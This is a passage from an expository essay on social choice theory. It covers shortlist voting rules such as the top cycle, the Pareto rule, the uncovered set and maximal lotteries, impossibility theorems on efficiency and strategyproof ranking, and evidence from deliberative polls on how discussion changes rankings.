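| Ranked Pairs | The top of a ranking built by accepting majority wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Positive involvement |
| Split Cycle | Every option that is still undefeated after the narrowest wins in each cycle are deleted | Resolvability |

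All four rules are efficient, so efficiency does not cause the conflict. Allowing dominated options would not remove it, since the Condorcet winner criterion and positive involvement already exclude them.

The proof uses five options and starts with 219 voters. It refers to three of the options, called x, y and z here, and to the lemma about defensible options.

1. Only x and z are defensible, and z loses to every other option. The list must be {x}.
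2. Another 26 voters join, all with x in first place, so x stays on the list. If other options are now listed too, one more voter can make x the only one.
3. Seven voters who rank z first leave. Now z can't be on the list, because it would then still be there if they came back. The only other defensible option is y, so the list is {y}.
4. Another 23 voters join, all with y in first place. Again y stays, and if necessary one more voter makes it the only option listed.
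5. Seven more voters who rank z first leave, so z still can't be on the list. But z is now the only defensible option, which is a contradiction.

Allowing more than one extra voter to break a tie doesn't help. If the limit is ten, the proof works with ten copies of every voter. Even a limit of 1/262 of the voters (about 0.4%), which grows with the electorate, is not enough.

Holliday's earlier theorem, in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024), needed a fifth condition, that the list depend only on the order of the majority margins by size. Many standard methods satisfy this condition, but a group has no obvious reason to insist on it. Holliday left open whether some method that violates it could satisfy the other four. The new theorem shows that none can if there may be five options. The old proof needed only four options, and the four-option case without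 the fifth condition is still open. The new theorem also uses a stronger form of resolvability. The 2024 version required only that a new voter could reduce the list to some single option, whereas the new one requires that, for each listed option, a new voter could reduce the list to that option alone.

For a shortlist, resolvability is the easiest of the four conditions to give up, since a panel often wants more than one name. Split Cycle departs from it only slightly. With four options and six different margins, there are 1,920 patterns of margins, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one. Split Cycle lists two options in 104 of these patterns and one in the rest. The uncovered set lists more than one option in 960.

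### Lotteries instead of lists

Options are clones if they are next to each other in every voter's ranking, as c and d are in the three-voter example. Independence of clones requires that withdrawing a clone change neither which options outside the group are listed nor whether any clone is listed. The Borda rule violates this, because withdrawing c adds a and b to its list. Holliday's 2026 theorem also holds with independence of clones in place of the Condorcet loser criterion.

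Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that no list rule can satisfy both independence of clones and even the weaker form of reinforcement. They assume, among other basic conditions, that one new voter can always reduce the list to a single option. They construct six groups of voters for which any such rule must list both x and y. Reinforcement then requires the rule to list both when these groups merge in any proportions. Some of the merged groups are so far from a change in the result that one new voter cannot break the tie, which contradicts the assumption.

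This theorem does not apply to the Pareto rule because the rule fails resolvability. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) say in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that it satisfies the other two conditions, and they call it "rather indecisive".

A rule that returns probabilities can satisfy both conditions and still be decisive. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that, if we draw an option with these probabilities and compare it with any fixed option, the drawn option's expected majority margin is never negative. Such a lottery always exists, and there is only one if the number of voters is odd.

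In the five-voter example above, y beats x by a margin of 3, x beats z by 1, and z beats y by 1. The maximal lottery gives z a probability of 3/5 and x and y 1/5 each. Against x, the lottery draws y one time in five and wins by 3, and it draws z three times in five and loses by 1, so its average margin is zero. The average margin is also zero against y and z.

Maximal lotteries satisfy the weaker form of reinforcement because margins add up. If no option beats a lottery on average in either of two groups, none does in the combined group. Maximal lotteries also choose a Condorcet winner with certainty. They avoid the conflict in the nine-voter example because the first group gives each option a probability of one third and the second chooses x with certainty, so the groups disagree and reinforcement doesn't apply. Under the same basic conditions, and with no limit on the number of possible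 options, Brandl and Brandt prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies this form of reinforcement and a stronger version of independence of clones, which also specifies how clones share their probability. This extends an earlier result by Brandl and colleagues from electorates described by the share of voters with each ranking to electorates with a finite number of voters.

Dominated options always have a probability of zero. In the three-voter example, a, b and d each get one third, and withdrawing c does not change these probabilities.

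Lotteries do not avoid every conflict, though. Holliday points out that if a rule always chooses a Condorcet winner and never a Condorcet loser, adding a voter who ranks x first must sometimes reduce x's chances. In the five-voter example, the two new voters with the ranking (x, y, z) reduce x's probability from 1/5 to zero.

### What a probability adds

A list shows only whether an option is included, while a probability can reflect how much support it has. In the earlier example with 999 like-minded voters and one dissenter, the Pareto rule lists all four options. Random dictatorship, which picks a random voter's favourite, chooses a with probability 99.9% and c with probability 0.1%. The maximal lottery chooses a with certainty.

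If the group is willing to let chance decide, the probabilities can also be used to pick a single winner, a choice that a list leaves to someone else. Brandl and colleagues think that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but that a small group that often has to choose a meeting place might welcome one. The probabilities can also stand for shares of time or money. For example, a maximal lottery that gives a, b and d one third each could be used to divide a budget equally among three projects.

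If an official or a later discussion will choose from the list, only the essential set matters, not the probabilities. The essential set is the list of options that can have a positive probability, and it fails reinforcement. In the nine-voter example, it is {x, y, z} for the first group and {x} for the second, but {z} for both together.

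## Can an efficient list rule resist strategic ranking?

An efficient rule leaves out options that are dominated in the submitted rankings. If some voters submit false rankings, the list can still contain an option that everyone actually ranks below another. A group therefore has good reason to want a strategyproof rule, under which no voter can get a better list by submitting a false ranking.

A voter's ranking of the candidates shows which of two single winners she prefers, but not always which of two lists. A voter with the ranking (a, b, d, c) prefers {a} to {b}, but whether she prefers {b} to {a, d} depends on who will choose from {a, d} and what she knows about that person. Theorists have therefore defined several ways to compare lists, and whether an efficient list rule can resist strategic ranking depends on which one is used.

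### Three ways to compare lists

In 1977, Jerry Kelly introduced a comparison for a voter who knows nothing about how the final choice will be made. She prefers one list to a different list if every option on the first is at least as good as every option on the second. The voter above prefers {a} to {a, b}, and {a, b} to {d}. Kelly's comparison does not rank {a, b} against {a, b, d}, even though dropping d looks like an improvement, because whoever makes the final choice might pick a from the longer list and b from the shorter one.

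Fishburn's comparison, which goes back to Peter Fishburn's work in 1972, assumes that a chairperson will choose according to a fixed ranking that the voter doesn't know. Dropping d can then only help. A chairperson who would have picked a or b still picks the same option, and one who would have picked d now picks a or b. In general, a voter prefers a new list to an old one if every added option is better than everything on the old list and every removed option is worse than everything on the new list. The comparison also suits a lottery in which each option has a fixed weight that the voter doesn't know. The weaker kind of efficiency that the top cycle satisfies is based on the same comparison.

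Neither comparison ranks {b} against {a, d}. The expected-utility comparison does, because it assumes that the voter gives each option a value and a probability of being chosen. Once she knows the list, she scales up the probabilities of the listed options in proportion so that they sum to 1. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* has an example with three options, here called a, b and d, with values 3, 2 and 1. If all listed options are equally likely, {a, d} has an expected value of 2, the same as {b}. If the voter's probabilities for a, b and d are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a has a 2/7 chance of being chosen from {a, d}. The list's expected value is then about 1.6, so she prefers {b}.

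| Lists | Kelly | Fishburn | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} or {a, b} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| {a, b} or {a, b, d} | no answer | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| {b} or {a, d} | no answer | no answer | depends on the voter's values and probabilities |

A false ranking counts as a successful manipulation only if the voter prefers the new list. If the comparison does not rank the two lists, the false ranking does not count. A rule can therefore resist manipulation most easily under Kelly's comparison and least easily under expected utility.

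The answer depends heavily on whether a lie counts against the rule when the voter can't compare the list it produces with the honest one. In 2002, Ching and Zhou counted such lies against the rule. They required the honest list to be at least as good, by Fishburn's comparison, as every list the voter could get by lying, and found that only dictatorships and rules that always return the same list pass.

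### One false ranking under six rules

Brandt and Lederer illustrate manipulation with five voters. Voters 1 and 2 submit (a, b, c), voters 3 and 4 submit (c, a, b), and voter 5's true ranking is (b, c, a). Under plurality rule, a and c have two first places each, so the list is {a, c}. If voter 5 submits (c, b, a) instead, c has three first places and the list is {c}. Voter 5 prefers c to a, so {c} is better for voter 5 than {a, c} under all three comparisons.

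| Rule | List if voter 5 is honest | List if voter 5 submits (c, b, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a, c | c |
| Borda | a | a, c |
| Top cycle | a, b, c | c |
| Uncovered set | a, b, c | c |
| Every voter's favourite | a, b, c | a, c |
| Pareto rule | a, b, c | a, b, c |

The lie also works under the Borda rule, where it puts c on the list beside voter 5's last choice. It backfires under the rule that lists every voter's favourite, because b drops out. Under the top cycle and the uncovered set, voter 5 gets rid of a but also loses b, her favourite. This is not a gain under Kelly's comparison or Fishburn's. But suppose she values b, c and a at 10, 9 and 0, and expects a fair lottery over the list. The list from honest voting is then worth 6.3 to her and {c} is worth 9, so she gains by lying.

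### What passes under Kelly's comparison

If rankings have no ties, the top cycle is strategyproof under Kelly's comparison, and so are four efficient rules: the Pareto rule, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set.

Felix Brandt found a simple condition that explains most of these results. The list must stay the same when a voter moves an unlisted option down. Suppose a rule meets this condition, and a voter gets the list X by ranking honestly but could get a list Y, which she prefers by Kelly's comparison, by ranking falsely. Consider a third ranking that puts the options in Y first, in the order of the false ranking, then the rest of X in their true order, and then everything else. Changing the true ranking into this one lowers only options outside X, so the list must still be X. Changing the false ranking into it lowers only options outside Y, so the list must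 also be Y, which is a contradiction because X and Y are different.

The uncovered set doesn't meet this condition, but it contains the bipartisan set, which does. Suppose a voter could improve the uncovered set, in Kelly's sense, by submitting a false ranking. Every option on the new list would then be at least as good for that voter as every option on the old one, and the same would be true of the bipartisan sets inside them. Since no voter can improve the bipartisan set this way, it would have to be the same single option both times. Without majority ties, that option would be a Condorcet winner both times, so the uncovered set would contain only that option and would not have changed either.

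This protection makes lists longer. *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving* (Brandt and Geist, 2016) reports a computer search for efficient majority-based rules with short lists. With six options and every pattern of majorities equally likely, the shortest lists contain 18% of the options on average, or just over one name. Among the rules found that are also strategyproof under Kelly's comparison, the shortest lists average 45% of the options, compared with 50% for the bipartisan set and 56% for the uncovered set.

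### Efficient rules that pass under Fishburn's comparison

When rankings have no ties, two efficient rules that are also anonymous and neutral resist strategic ranking under Fishburn's comparison. One is the omninomination rule, which lists every voter's favourite. A voter who puts a different option first may remove her true favourite from the list, which is never an improvement for her. If her favourite stays on because somebody else also ranks it first, she can at most add an option she likes less.

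The Pareto rule is the other. When a voter ranks honestly, her favourite is always on the Pareto list, so any list she prefers by Fishburn's comparison must keep it. An option added to that list would have to be better than her favourite, which is impossible, so a better list can only leave options out. Suppose she lies and gets a better list that leaves out w. Then some option y on the new list dominates w in the submitted rankings, so all the other voters prefer y to w. By Fishburn's comparison, she must truly prefer y to w as well. But then y already dominated w in the honest rankings, so w was not on the honest list.

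Neither rule depends on how many voters support an option. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Brill, 2011) looks for conditions that guarantee strategyproofness under Fishburn's comparison and a more demanding one by Peter Gärdenfors. One rule that is strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison lists only the Condorcet winner if there is one, and every undominated option otherwise. In the earlier example with 999 like-minded voters and one dissenter, this rule lists only a, while the favourites rule lists two options.

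### Majority-based rules must give something up

With five or more options, no majority-based rule is both efficient and strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison, as Brandt and Geist proved for strict rankings and an odd number of voters. With up to four options, the uncovered set is both. Five voters are enough to show how it fails with five options:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
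|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | b | a | a | b | e |
| Second | e | e | c | c | d |
| Third | c | c | e | d | b |
| Fourth | d | d | d | a | c |
| Worst | a | b | b | e | a |

Here a beats e, e beats b, c and d, and each of those three beats a. Also, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats b. No option covers another, so the uncovered set contains all five. Now suppose voter 1 submits (b, c, e, a, d), which swaps e with c and d with a. Both comparisons were 3–2, so both flip. Option c now covers a, and e covers d, so the uncovered set becomes {b, c, e}. Voter 1 has removed the two options she likes least. The top cycle contains all five options before and after the lie.

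An efficient majority-based rule must choose its list from the uncovered set, but it could list only part of that set. The rest of the proof shows that this doesn't help. For example, if a rule listed only e at the first pattern of majorities, then in some group with those majorities, a voter with the ranking (b, c, d, a, e) could lie to make a the Condorcet winner. Similar lies rule out every other shorter list, so the rule must list all five options there. It must also list {b, c, e} at the second pattern, so voter 1's lie works against any efficient majority-based rule.

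There are about 10^18 majority-based rules for five options, far too many to check individually. Brandt and Geist wrote the requirements as more than three million constraints, and a SAT solver showed within seconds that they contradict one another. They then found 16 constraints that are contradictory on their own and turned them into a proof that people can check by hand and that needs only seven voters. The result extends to more options because adding an option that loses to every other option doesn't change the uncovered set, so a suitable rule for six options would yield one for five.

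### What singles out the top cycle

The top cycle resists strategic ranking under Fishburn's comparison. Suppose a voter could shrink it from X to a smaller list Y that she prefers by misreporting her ranking. She must truly rank everything in Y above the options she removed, so Y does at least as well against those options under her true ranking. Every member of Y therefore already beat them when she was honest, which contradicts X being the smallest set that beats everything outside it. A similar argument applies if she tries to bring in new options. She must prefer them to everything in X, so lying can only weaken them against X, which already beat them.

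A group of voters who coordinate their lies can't get a list that they all prefer either.

Brandt and Lederer prove that the top cycle is the only rule that is strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison and meets three other conditions:

- It uses only the margin of each comparison, meaning how many more voters prefer one option than the other.
- The list stays the same if we replace each voter with the same number of identical copies.
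- Every non-empty list is the result at some profile.

The rule that lists a Condorcet winner if there is one and every option otherwise is also strategyproof, but the last condition excludes it. If we instead require only that the rule be neutral and that each option sometimes be listed alone, a rule that also meets the first two conditions is strategyproof only if every listed option always beats every unlisted one.

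In the three-voter example, with the rankings (a, b, d, c), (b, d, c, a) and (d, c, a, b), the only list that passes this test contains all four options. Every rule of this kind must therefore list c, although all three voters prefer d to c. No such rule is Pareto efficient, however it uses the margins.

The theorem depends on the rule having to work for groups of any size. If there are always three voters, a margin of three means that everyone agrees, so the Pareto rule can be computed from the margins alone. It is efficient and meets all the other conditions. When the number of voters varies, the margins don't show whether a preference was unanimous, as in an earlier example.

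Choosing the top cycle of the undominated options avoids the conflict because it uses this extra information. It meets all the other conditions, including strategyproofness under Fishburn's comparison, and it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

A group that deletes the dominated options only after finding the top cycle loses this protection. In the earlier example with f, the rankings are (a, b, d, f, c), (b, d, c, a, f) and (f, d, c, a, b), and this procedure gives {a, b, d, f}. If voter 1 swaps f and c in her ranking, f no longer beats anything and drops out of the top cycle. The list becomes {a, b, d}, without the option she ranks below the other three. If the group deletes the dominated option c first, the list is {a, b, d} whether or not she makes this swap.

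### When voters weigh up the odds

The protection weakens if voters know that a fair lottery will choose from the list. A voter with the ranking (a, b, d, c) then prefers {a, d} to {b, c} whatever values she attaches to the options, since she ranks a above b and d above c. Fishburn's comparison does not rank these two lists. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) shows that, even if only gains of this kind count, no rule is strategyproof, efficient and certain to pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. The top cycle of the undominated options is efficient and picks the Condorcet winner, so some voter can manipulate it.

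John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz considered two extreme kinds of voter in 2000. Optimists judge a list by its best option, and pessimists judge it by its worst. If there are at least three options and an anonymous rule sometimes lists each of them alone, then an optimist or a pessimist can sometimes gain by lying about their ranking, unless the list always contains every voter's favourite.

Even the rule that lists every voter's favourite can be manipulated when voters calculate expected utility. Suppose three voters have the rankings (a, b, c), (a, b, c) and (c, a, b), so the list is {a, c}. If voter 2 values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0 and expects a fair lottery over the list, its expected utility to her is 5. She can rank b first without losing a, because voter 1 still ranks a first. The list becomes {a, b, c}, which raises her expected utility to about 6.3.

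In 2001, Barberà, Dutta and Sen determined which rules are strategyproof in this setting when there are at least three options. They considered only rules that choose a list whenever it is every voter's favourite. If voters can have any beliefs about the final choice, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. If they all expect a fair lottery, the only other strategyproof rules are those that list the favourites of two fixed voters. Each of the two gives half the probability to the option she names, so she can't do better than to name her true favourite. In the example above, voter 2 gained because a third person's favourite was on the list and she could reduce its chances.

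The rule that lists the favourites of two fixed voters resists strategic ranking only if those voters think each listed option is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose one voter values x at 10, z at 9 and y at 0, and the other voter's favourite is y. If she thinks that x and y are equally likely to be chosen but z is eight times as likely as either, {x, y} is worth 5 to her and {z, y} is worth 8, so she should name z instead of x. *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2025) shows that for almost all beliefs that voters might share, only dictatorships remain possible. If they all believe the chances are equal, the rule with two voters is possible too.

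*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* examines rules that use chance to choose the list itself. If voters' beliefs can vary, the only strategyproof rules draw one voter with fixed odds and list that voter's favourite. If voters expect a fair lottery at the last step, the rule can instead draw a pair of voters and list both their favourites. There are no other possibilities with four or more options, but some further rules exist with exactly three options and at least four voters.

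Drawing a pair at random is at least fair. In the three-voter example, it gives {a, b}, {a, d} and {b, d} a one-in-three chance each, and it never lists c. But it can't produce a shortlist of more than two options, and it ignores compromises that are nobody's favourite.

### Ties in the rankings

Most of these positive results assume that no voter is indifferent between two options. *Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) gives an example by Allan Feldman in which a voter with ties can gain by misreporting them. Voter 1 likes a best and is indifferent between b and c. Voter 2 is also indifferent between b and c but prefers both to a. No option is dominated, so the Pareto rule lists all three. If voter 1 pretends to prefer b to c, then b dominates c and the list becomes {a, b}. A chairperson who picks from the list using the ranking (c, a, b) would have picked c and now picks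 a, which voter 1 prefers. Under any other ranking, the result is just as good for voter 1 as before.

The problem is not specific to the Pareto rule. Brandt, Saile and Stricker prove that, with at least three options and three voters, no anonymous and efficient rule is strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison if voters can be indifferent. The proof is short if the rule must also be neutral, and it then needs only two voters:

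1. Let the rankings be (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). Both voters prefer b to c, and the rule must treat a and b alike, so it lists {a, b}.
2. Now let voter 2 be indifferent between b and c and rank a last. Option b dominates c, so c is not on the list. If the rule listed only a, voter 2 would submit (b, a, c) and get {a, b}. If it listed only b, voter 2 in step 1 would pretend to have the new ranking and get {b}. So the list is {a, b}.
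3. Finally, let voter 1 also be indifferent between b and c, with a first. The rule must list both b and c or neither. If it lists both, voter 1 will submit (a, b, c) and get {a, b}, which is better. If it lists neither, the list is {a}, and voter 1 in step 2 would pretend to be indifferent to get it.

The proof is much harder without neutrality. There are about 10^384 anonymous rules for three voters and three options. A SAT solver again found the contradiction, and the proof uses 21 profiles. Brandt, Saile and Stricker verified it with the proof checker Isabelle and showed that no proof of this form can use fewer than 19 profiles.

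A group can avoid this theorem by weakening one of its conditions. If an option counts as dominated only when every voter strictly prefers the same alternative, listing every voter's favourites meets all the conditions. The theorem also doesn't apply if each voter sorts the options into just two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. Then approval voting, which lists the options that the most voters find acceptable, is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof.

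Under Kelly's weaker comparison, the Pareto rule remains strategyproof when there are ties. Most of the shorter lists do not. With at least three options and four voters, every rule that always picks the Condorcet winner is open to manipulation, including the top cycle and the uncovered set. In their paper on indecisive rules, Brandt and colleagues prove three theorems that together cover nearly all familiar rules:

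| Class of rules | Examples | If the rule is strategyproof under Kelly's comparison | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that use only the positions each option occupies in the rankings | Plurality, Borda | It sometimes lists a dominated option | 4 options and 3 voters, or 5 options and 2 voters |
| Rules that use only the number of voters who prefer each option to each other option | Pareto rule, top cycle, Borda | If it is efficient, it always lists at least one favourite of every voter | 3 options |
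| Rules under which every option is sometimes listed alone | Plurality, Pareto rule, Borda | It sometimes lists an option that loses to every other | 3 options and 4 voters |

The proof for rules based on positions shows that strategyproofness and efficiency would force such a rule to list a favourite of every voter, which it can't always do. Suppose voter 1 ranks a and b tied for first and c and d tied for last. Voter 2 has the opposite ranking, and voter 3 ranks a first and the rest tied for last. Then a dominates b. If b and c trade places in the first two voters' rankings, a dominates c instead, and if b and d trade places, a dominates d. Each option occupies the same positions in all three cases, though in different voters' rankings, so the rule must return the same list. Efficiency then excludes b, c and d, leaving only a, which is tied for last in voter 2's ranking.

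The second theorem allows efficient rules, but only ones with long lists whenever voters' favourites differ. Brandt and colleagues also describe an efficient, anonymous and strategyproof rule that falls outside that class and doesn't always list every voter's favourite. It follows the Pareto rule except when all voters but one have the same option among their favourites. It then also removes any option that at most one voter prefers to that shared favourite and at least two voters like less. With 999 like-minded voters and one dissenter, this rule lists only a, but with 998 like-minded voters and two dissenters who submit the reverse ranking, it lists all four options again.

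## Does an efficient list lead to a good decision after discussion?

If all the voters keep their rankings, an efficient list always leads to an efficient decision, because nothing on the list is dominated. This holds whether an official, a lottery or another vote makes the final choice.

A list that contains dominated options also leads to an efficient decision if two conditions hold. For each dominated option, the list contains an option that dominates it, and the final stage respects unanimity, meaning that it never picks an option if everyone prefers another one on the list.

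The top cycle always meets the first condition. If everyone prefers y to x, then x doesn't beat y, and since members of the top cycle beat everything outside it, x can be a member only if y is too. In the three-voter example, with the rankings (a, b, d, c), (b, d, c, a) and (d, c, a, b), the top cycle contains all four options. If the group applies the Borda rule to them, it picks d. If it draws lots, or votes on pairs in certain orders, it may pick c, although all three voters prefer d.

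A list can also lead to a bad decision if it contains a dominated option but not the one that dominates it. Suppose the three voters list only a and c. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so c wins a majority vote. The vote respects unanimity because voter 1 prefers a to c, but the voters can no longer choose d, which dominates c.

### Shortlisting and choosing by majority

The two-stage majoritarian rules mentioned earlier make both the shortlist and the final choice. *Two-stage majoritarian choice* (Horan and Sprumont, 2022) starts with a fixed priority order of the options. A group might give priority to cheaper policies, to proposals tabled earlier, or to the chair's favourites. The first stage drops every option that loses to an option with higher priority. The second stage picks the remaining option that beats all the others. This is always the one with the lowest priority, because each remaining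 option beats every remaining option with higher priority.

| Priority, highest first | Shortlist | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| d, b, a, c | b, d | b |
| d, a, b, c | d | d |
| a, b, c, d | a | a |
| c, a, b, d | c | c |

The last row shows that such a rule can pick c, because c eliminates a, a eliminates b, and b eliminates d. Horan and Sprumont prove that an option can win under some priority order if and only if it is in the top cycle. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any member of the top cycle chosen, including a dominated one, unless the group deletes the dominated options first.

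These rules do respond sensibly to support. If the winner starts to beat an option that used to beat it, and nothing else changes, it still wins. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework of Multi-Stage Multi-Winner Voting*, show that shortlisting by points lacks this property. Suppose 11 voters use the Borda rule to list two of three options, then vote between those two:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
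|---|---|
| 5 | x, y, z |
| 2 | y, z, x |
| 2 | z, x, y |
| 2 | z, y, x |

Option x has 12 points, y has 11 and z has 10, so the list is {x, y}, and x wins by 7–4. If the last two voters move x up and submit (z, x, y), then x has 14 points, z has 10 and y has 9. The list becomes {x, z}, and x loses by 6–5 because the extra support for x removed y, the opponent that x could beat.

Horan and Sprumont prefer not to return lists at all. They argue that recommending several options at best postpones the decision and at worst leaves it to an arbitrary tie-break. But postponing it can be worthwhile if the group learns something in the meantime.

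### The value of keeping a dominated option

Suppose every member of a group is certain that option d is worth 0.5. Option c is worth 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. A discussion will reveal c's value, and the group will then choose.

| List | Worth if c is good (20%) | Worth if c is bad (80%) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c} | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {d} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {c, d} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

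Everyone ranks d above c, so an efficient list must leave c out. But everyone also prefers the list {c, d} to {d}. So a group can unanimously want a list to include an option that they all rank below another option on it.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers a person who first chooses a set of options and later chooses one option from it. The person has a preference for flexibility if a set is always at least as good as any of its subsets. In the simplest theory of choice, a set is only as good as its best member, so {c, d} could not be better than both {c} and {d}. Kreps allows it to be better, but requires that if an option adds nothing to a set, it adds nothing to any larger set that includes the first. He proves that the person then behaves as if they foresaw several possible future preferences and valued each set by adding up the worth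 of its best option under each one. The calculation for {c, d}, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, is an example.

The benefit of keeping c on the list depends on how accurate the discussion is. If the group learns nothing from the discussion, it will pick d anyway, and listing c has no benefit. Suppose the discussion gives the right verdict on c with probability q, whether c is good or bad. Choosing c after a favourable verdict is better than choosing d only if q is above 80%, because good versions of c are rare and a less accurate discussion would produce too many false positives. At 90%, the list {c, d} is worth 0.55, so the benefit of keeping c is half of what it would be with perfect information.

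The value of c also depends on who makes the final choice. A fair lottery would reduce the value of {c, d} to 0.35. If there is more than a one-in-four chance that the official who chooses will pick c regardless of the discussion, the group should list only d. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer commitment to flexibility, such as a dieter who may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. A group that doesn't trust how the final choice will be made has a similar reason to keep its list short.

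Some dominated options have no such value. If c and d are the same bid from the same supplier, except that c has a higher price, no discussion could make c the better choice. This case looks the same as the long shot in the rankings, because everyone puts d above c in both. A group that wants to keep promising long shots therefore needs to ask its members for more than rankings, such as what evidence would change their minds.

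### Every excluded option might have been the best

One reply is that places and attention are limited, and almost any rejected candidate has some chance of turning out best. If that chance were enough to justify a place, the panel would have to interview everyone.

Suppose there are many long shots like c, each with an independent 20% chance of being good. Adding the first to {d} raises the expected worth by 0.1. The second adds 0.08, the third adds 0.064, and each further one adds 20% less than the one before. If the effort of looking into an option takes away 0.07 of worth, the group should keep two long shots and reject the rest, even though each would still add something.

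A panel therefore has to weigh the benefit of keeping a dominated option against that of using the place for something else. An undominated option is usually the better choice, because for each rival on the list, at least one member already prefers it to that rival. But the example shows an exception. If d is everyone's favourite, all the other options are dominated, and a panel with two places and a useful discussion ahead has good reason to give the second place to the most promising of them.

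In *Shortlisting*, Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) describe the same trade-off for public votes. A longer list makes it easier to reach a good decision, but voters must form opinions about more options. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents vote on how to spend part of the city budget, each round attracts over 1,000 proposals, and only about 20 reach the ballot. Most of the rejected proposals probably have some supporters, so the organisers have to leave out some undominated options.

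### How discussion changes rankings

The argument for keeping c works only if discussion can change people's rankings. The best-known evidence comes from deliberative polls. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers interview them again.

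In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine such polls to see whether discussion brings rankings closer to being single-peaked, meaning that everyone's ranking fits the same line. The polls had between 132 and 343 participants, who ranked three to five options on a total of 13 issues. The measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit the same line. In the three-voter example the share is two thirds, because voters 1 and 2 both fit the line a, b, d, c, but no line fits all three. With strict rankings, the share can't fall below two thirds for three options, one third for four or two fifteenths for five.

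| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (electricity policies in Texas, sharing tax revenue between towns) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for electricity supply in Texas) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High (an airport, the Australian republic, the British monarchy) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The average change over all 13 issues was +0.101. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, came in the poll on tax revenue in New Haven, Connecticut. The options in that poll had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

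List and colleagues suggest that discussion works in three steps. First, people settle on a common way of seeing the issue, such as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then agree on where the options lie, with coal cheap and dirty, wind clean and expensive, and gas in between. Finally, each person finds a favourite point and ranks the options by their distance from it. People can do this without agreeing on which option is best. On nine of the 13 issues, two randomly chosen participants were less likely to have the same favourite after discussion than before.

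Discussion also changed which option the majority preferred. The Condorcet winner was different after the weekend on eight of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll with 232 participants, the number who ranked wind or solar power first fell from 103 to 65, while the number who ranked energy conservation first rose from 25 to 115. A group that had kept only the majority's favourite before the discussion would have dropped the later winner on most of these issues.

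The polls provide less evidence about dominated options. Every option was the favourite of at least four participants both before and after the weekend, so the Pareto rule would have listed everything both times. Discussion also didn't remove any actual cycles, because all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner. The polls show that rankings change a lot, but not that an option everyone ranks below another often turns out to be best.

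The share of participants whose rankings fit a common line rose by an average of 0.147 among those who knew more at the end and 0.052 among the others. On the three issues that had received the most attention, it rose by 0.081 among the better informed and fell by 0.106 among the rest. This suggests that people learned something rather than just copying political leaders, though the better informed may also have differed from the others in other ways.

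An experiment in New Haven provides stronger evidence that the discussion itself was responsible. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half tax revenue. In each group, most or all of the increase on tax revenue came around the time the group discussed it.

It isn't clear how far these findings extend. Nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas, and all participants had balanced briefings and moderators. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, says it is an open question whether the same would happen on other issues or in a whole electorate. He also notes that like-minded groups sometimes become more extreme when they talk. That is a concern for a hiring panel whose members already think alike.

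### Does a common line shorten the list?

A common line makes majority-based lists much shorter because it guarantees a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd and there are no ties.

The Pareto list may stay long after discussion. If everyone's rankings fit the same line, the list contains all the options from the leftmost voter's favourite to the rightmost voter's favourite. The leftmost voter prefers any option in this range to everything further right, and the rightmost voter prefers it to everything further left, so nothing dominates it. Options outside the range are excluded because everyone prefers the nearer of the two extreme favourites. Discussion that leads people to see an issue in the same terms therefore shortens the Pareto list only if someone at an extreme moves towards the others.

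### Discussion can also make things worse

Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) uses computer simulations of discussion, and its results partly support the optimistic view. Rankings tended to move closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties between favourites. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create majority cycles rather than remove them.

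People may also change their rankings for reasons other than evidence. *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences* (Ferreira et al.) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants discussed in writing how to distribute money. After ten minutes, their preferences were significantly more egalitarian, and the shift was larger than when people thought about the question alone. Ferreira et al. link the shift to participants coming to identify with their group.

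In the example with c, the changed ranking is better because the discussion reveals a fact. If members instead change their rankings to fit in with the group, keeping c on the list lets them choose it, but they may not have a good reason to.

Formal models of discussion don't settle whether dominated options deserve a second chance. List describes a theorem he published in 2011 about procedures in which the members' initial rankings completely determine their final rankings. With three or more options, it shows that nobody ever changes their mind if the procedure satisfies the following:

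- It works for every profile, and everyone ends with a proper ranking.
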